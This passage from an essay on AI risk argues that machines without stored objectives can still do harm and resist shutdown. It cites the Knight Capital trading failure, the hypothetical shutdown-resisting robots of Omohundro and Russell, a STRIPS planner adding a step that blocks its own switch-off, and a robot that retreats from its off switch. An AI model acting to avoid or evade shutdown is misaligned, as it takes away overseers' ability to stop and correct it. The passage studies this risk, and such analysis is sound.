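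Chapman and Suchman both describe serious harm that does not depend on a machine maximizing an alien goal. Neither concludes that a machine is safe because it has no stored objective.

### Harm without a maximizer

A simple program can do a lot of damage. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital kept sending orders because it did not register that it had already filled them. The software was more like the sphex wasp than a maximizer. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and Gwern mentions the incident as a case in which people struggled to intervene in time.

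It also did nothing to stop the staff from shutting it down. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot would resist, which makes them more dangerous, but resistance doesn't require maximizing either. Suppose a planner like STRIPS has a goal that is either satisfied or not, and every operator requires the robot to be switched on. If the planner's world model predicts that someone is about to switch the robot off, and one of its operators would prevent this, the planner can include that operator in its plan.

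A robot can evade shutdown without a stored objective. Allen's first layer would have made it retreat from a person reaching for a switch on its side, although nothing in the robot represented the switch or its own survival. Two people could easily have cornered Allen, because it could not predict their actions or find a new way to escape. A machine that could do both would be much harder to stop, even if its purposes were spread through its wiring as Allen's were.
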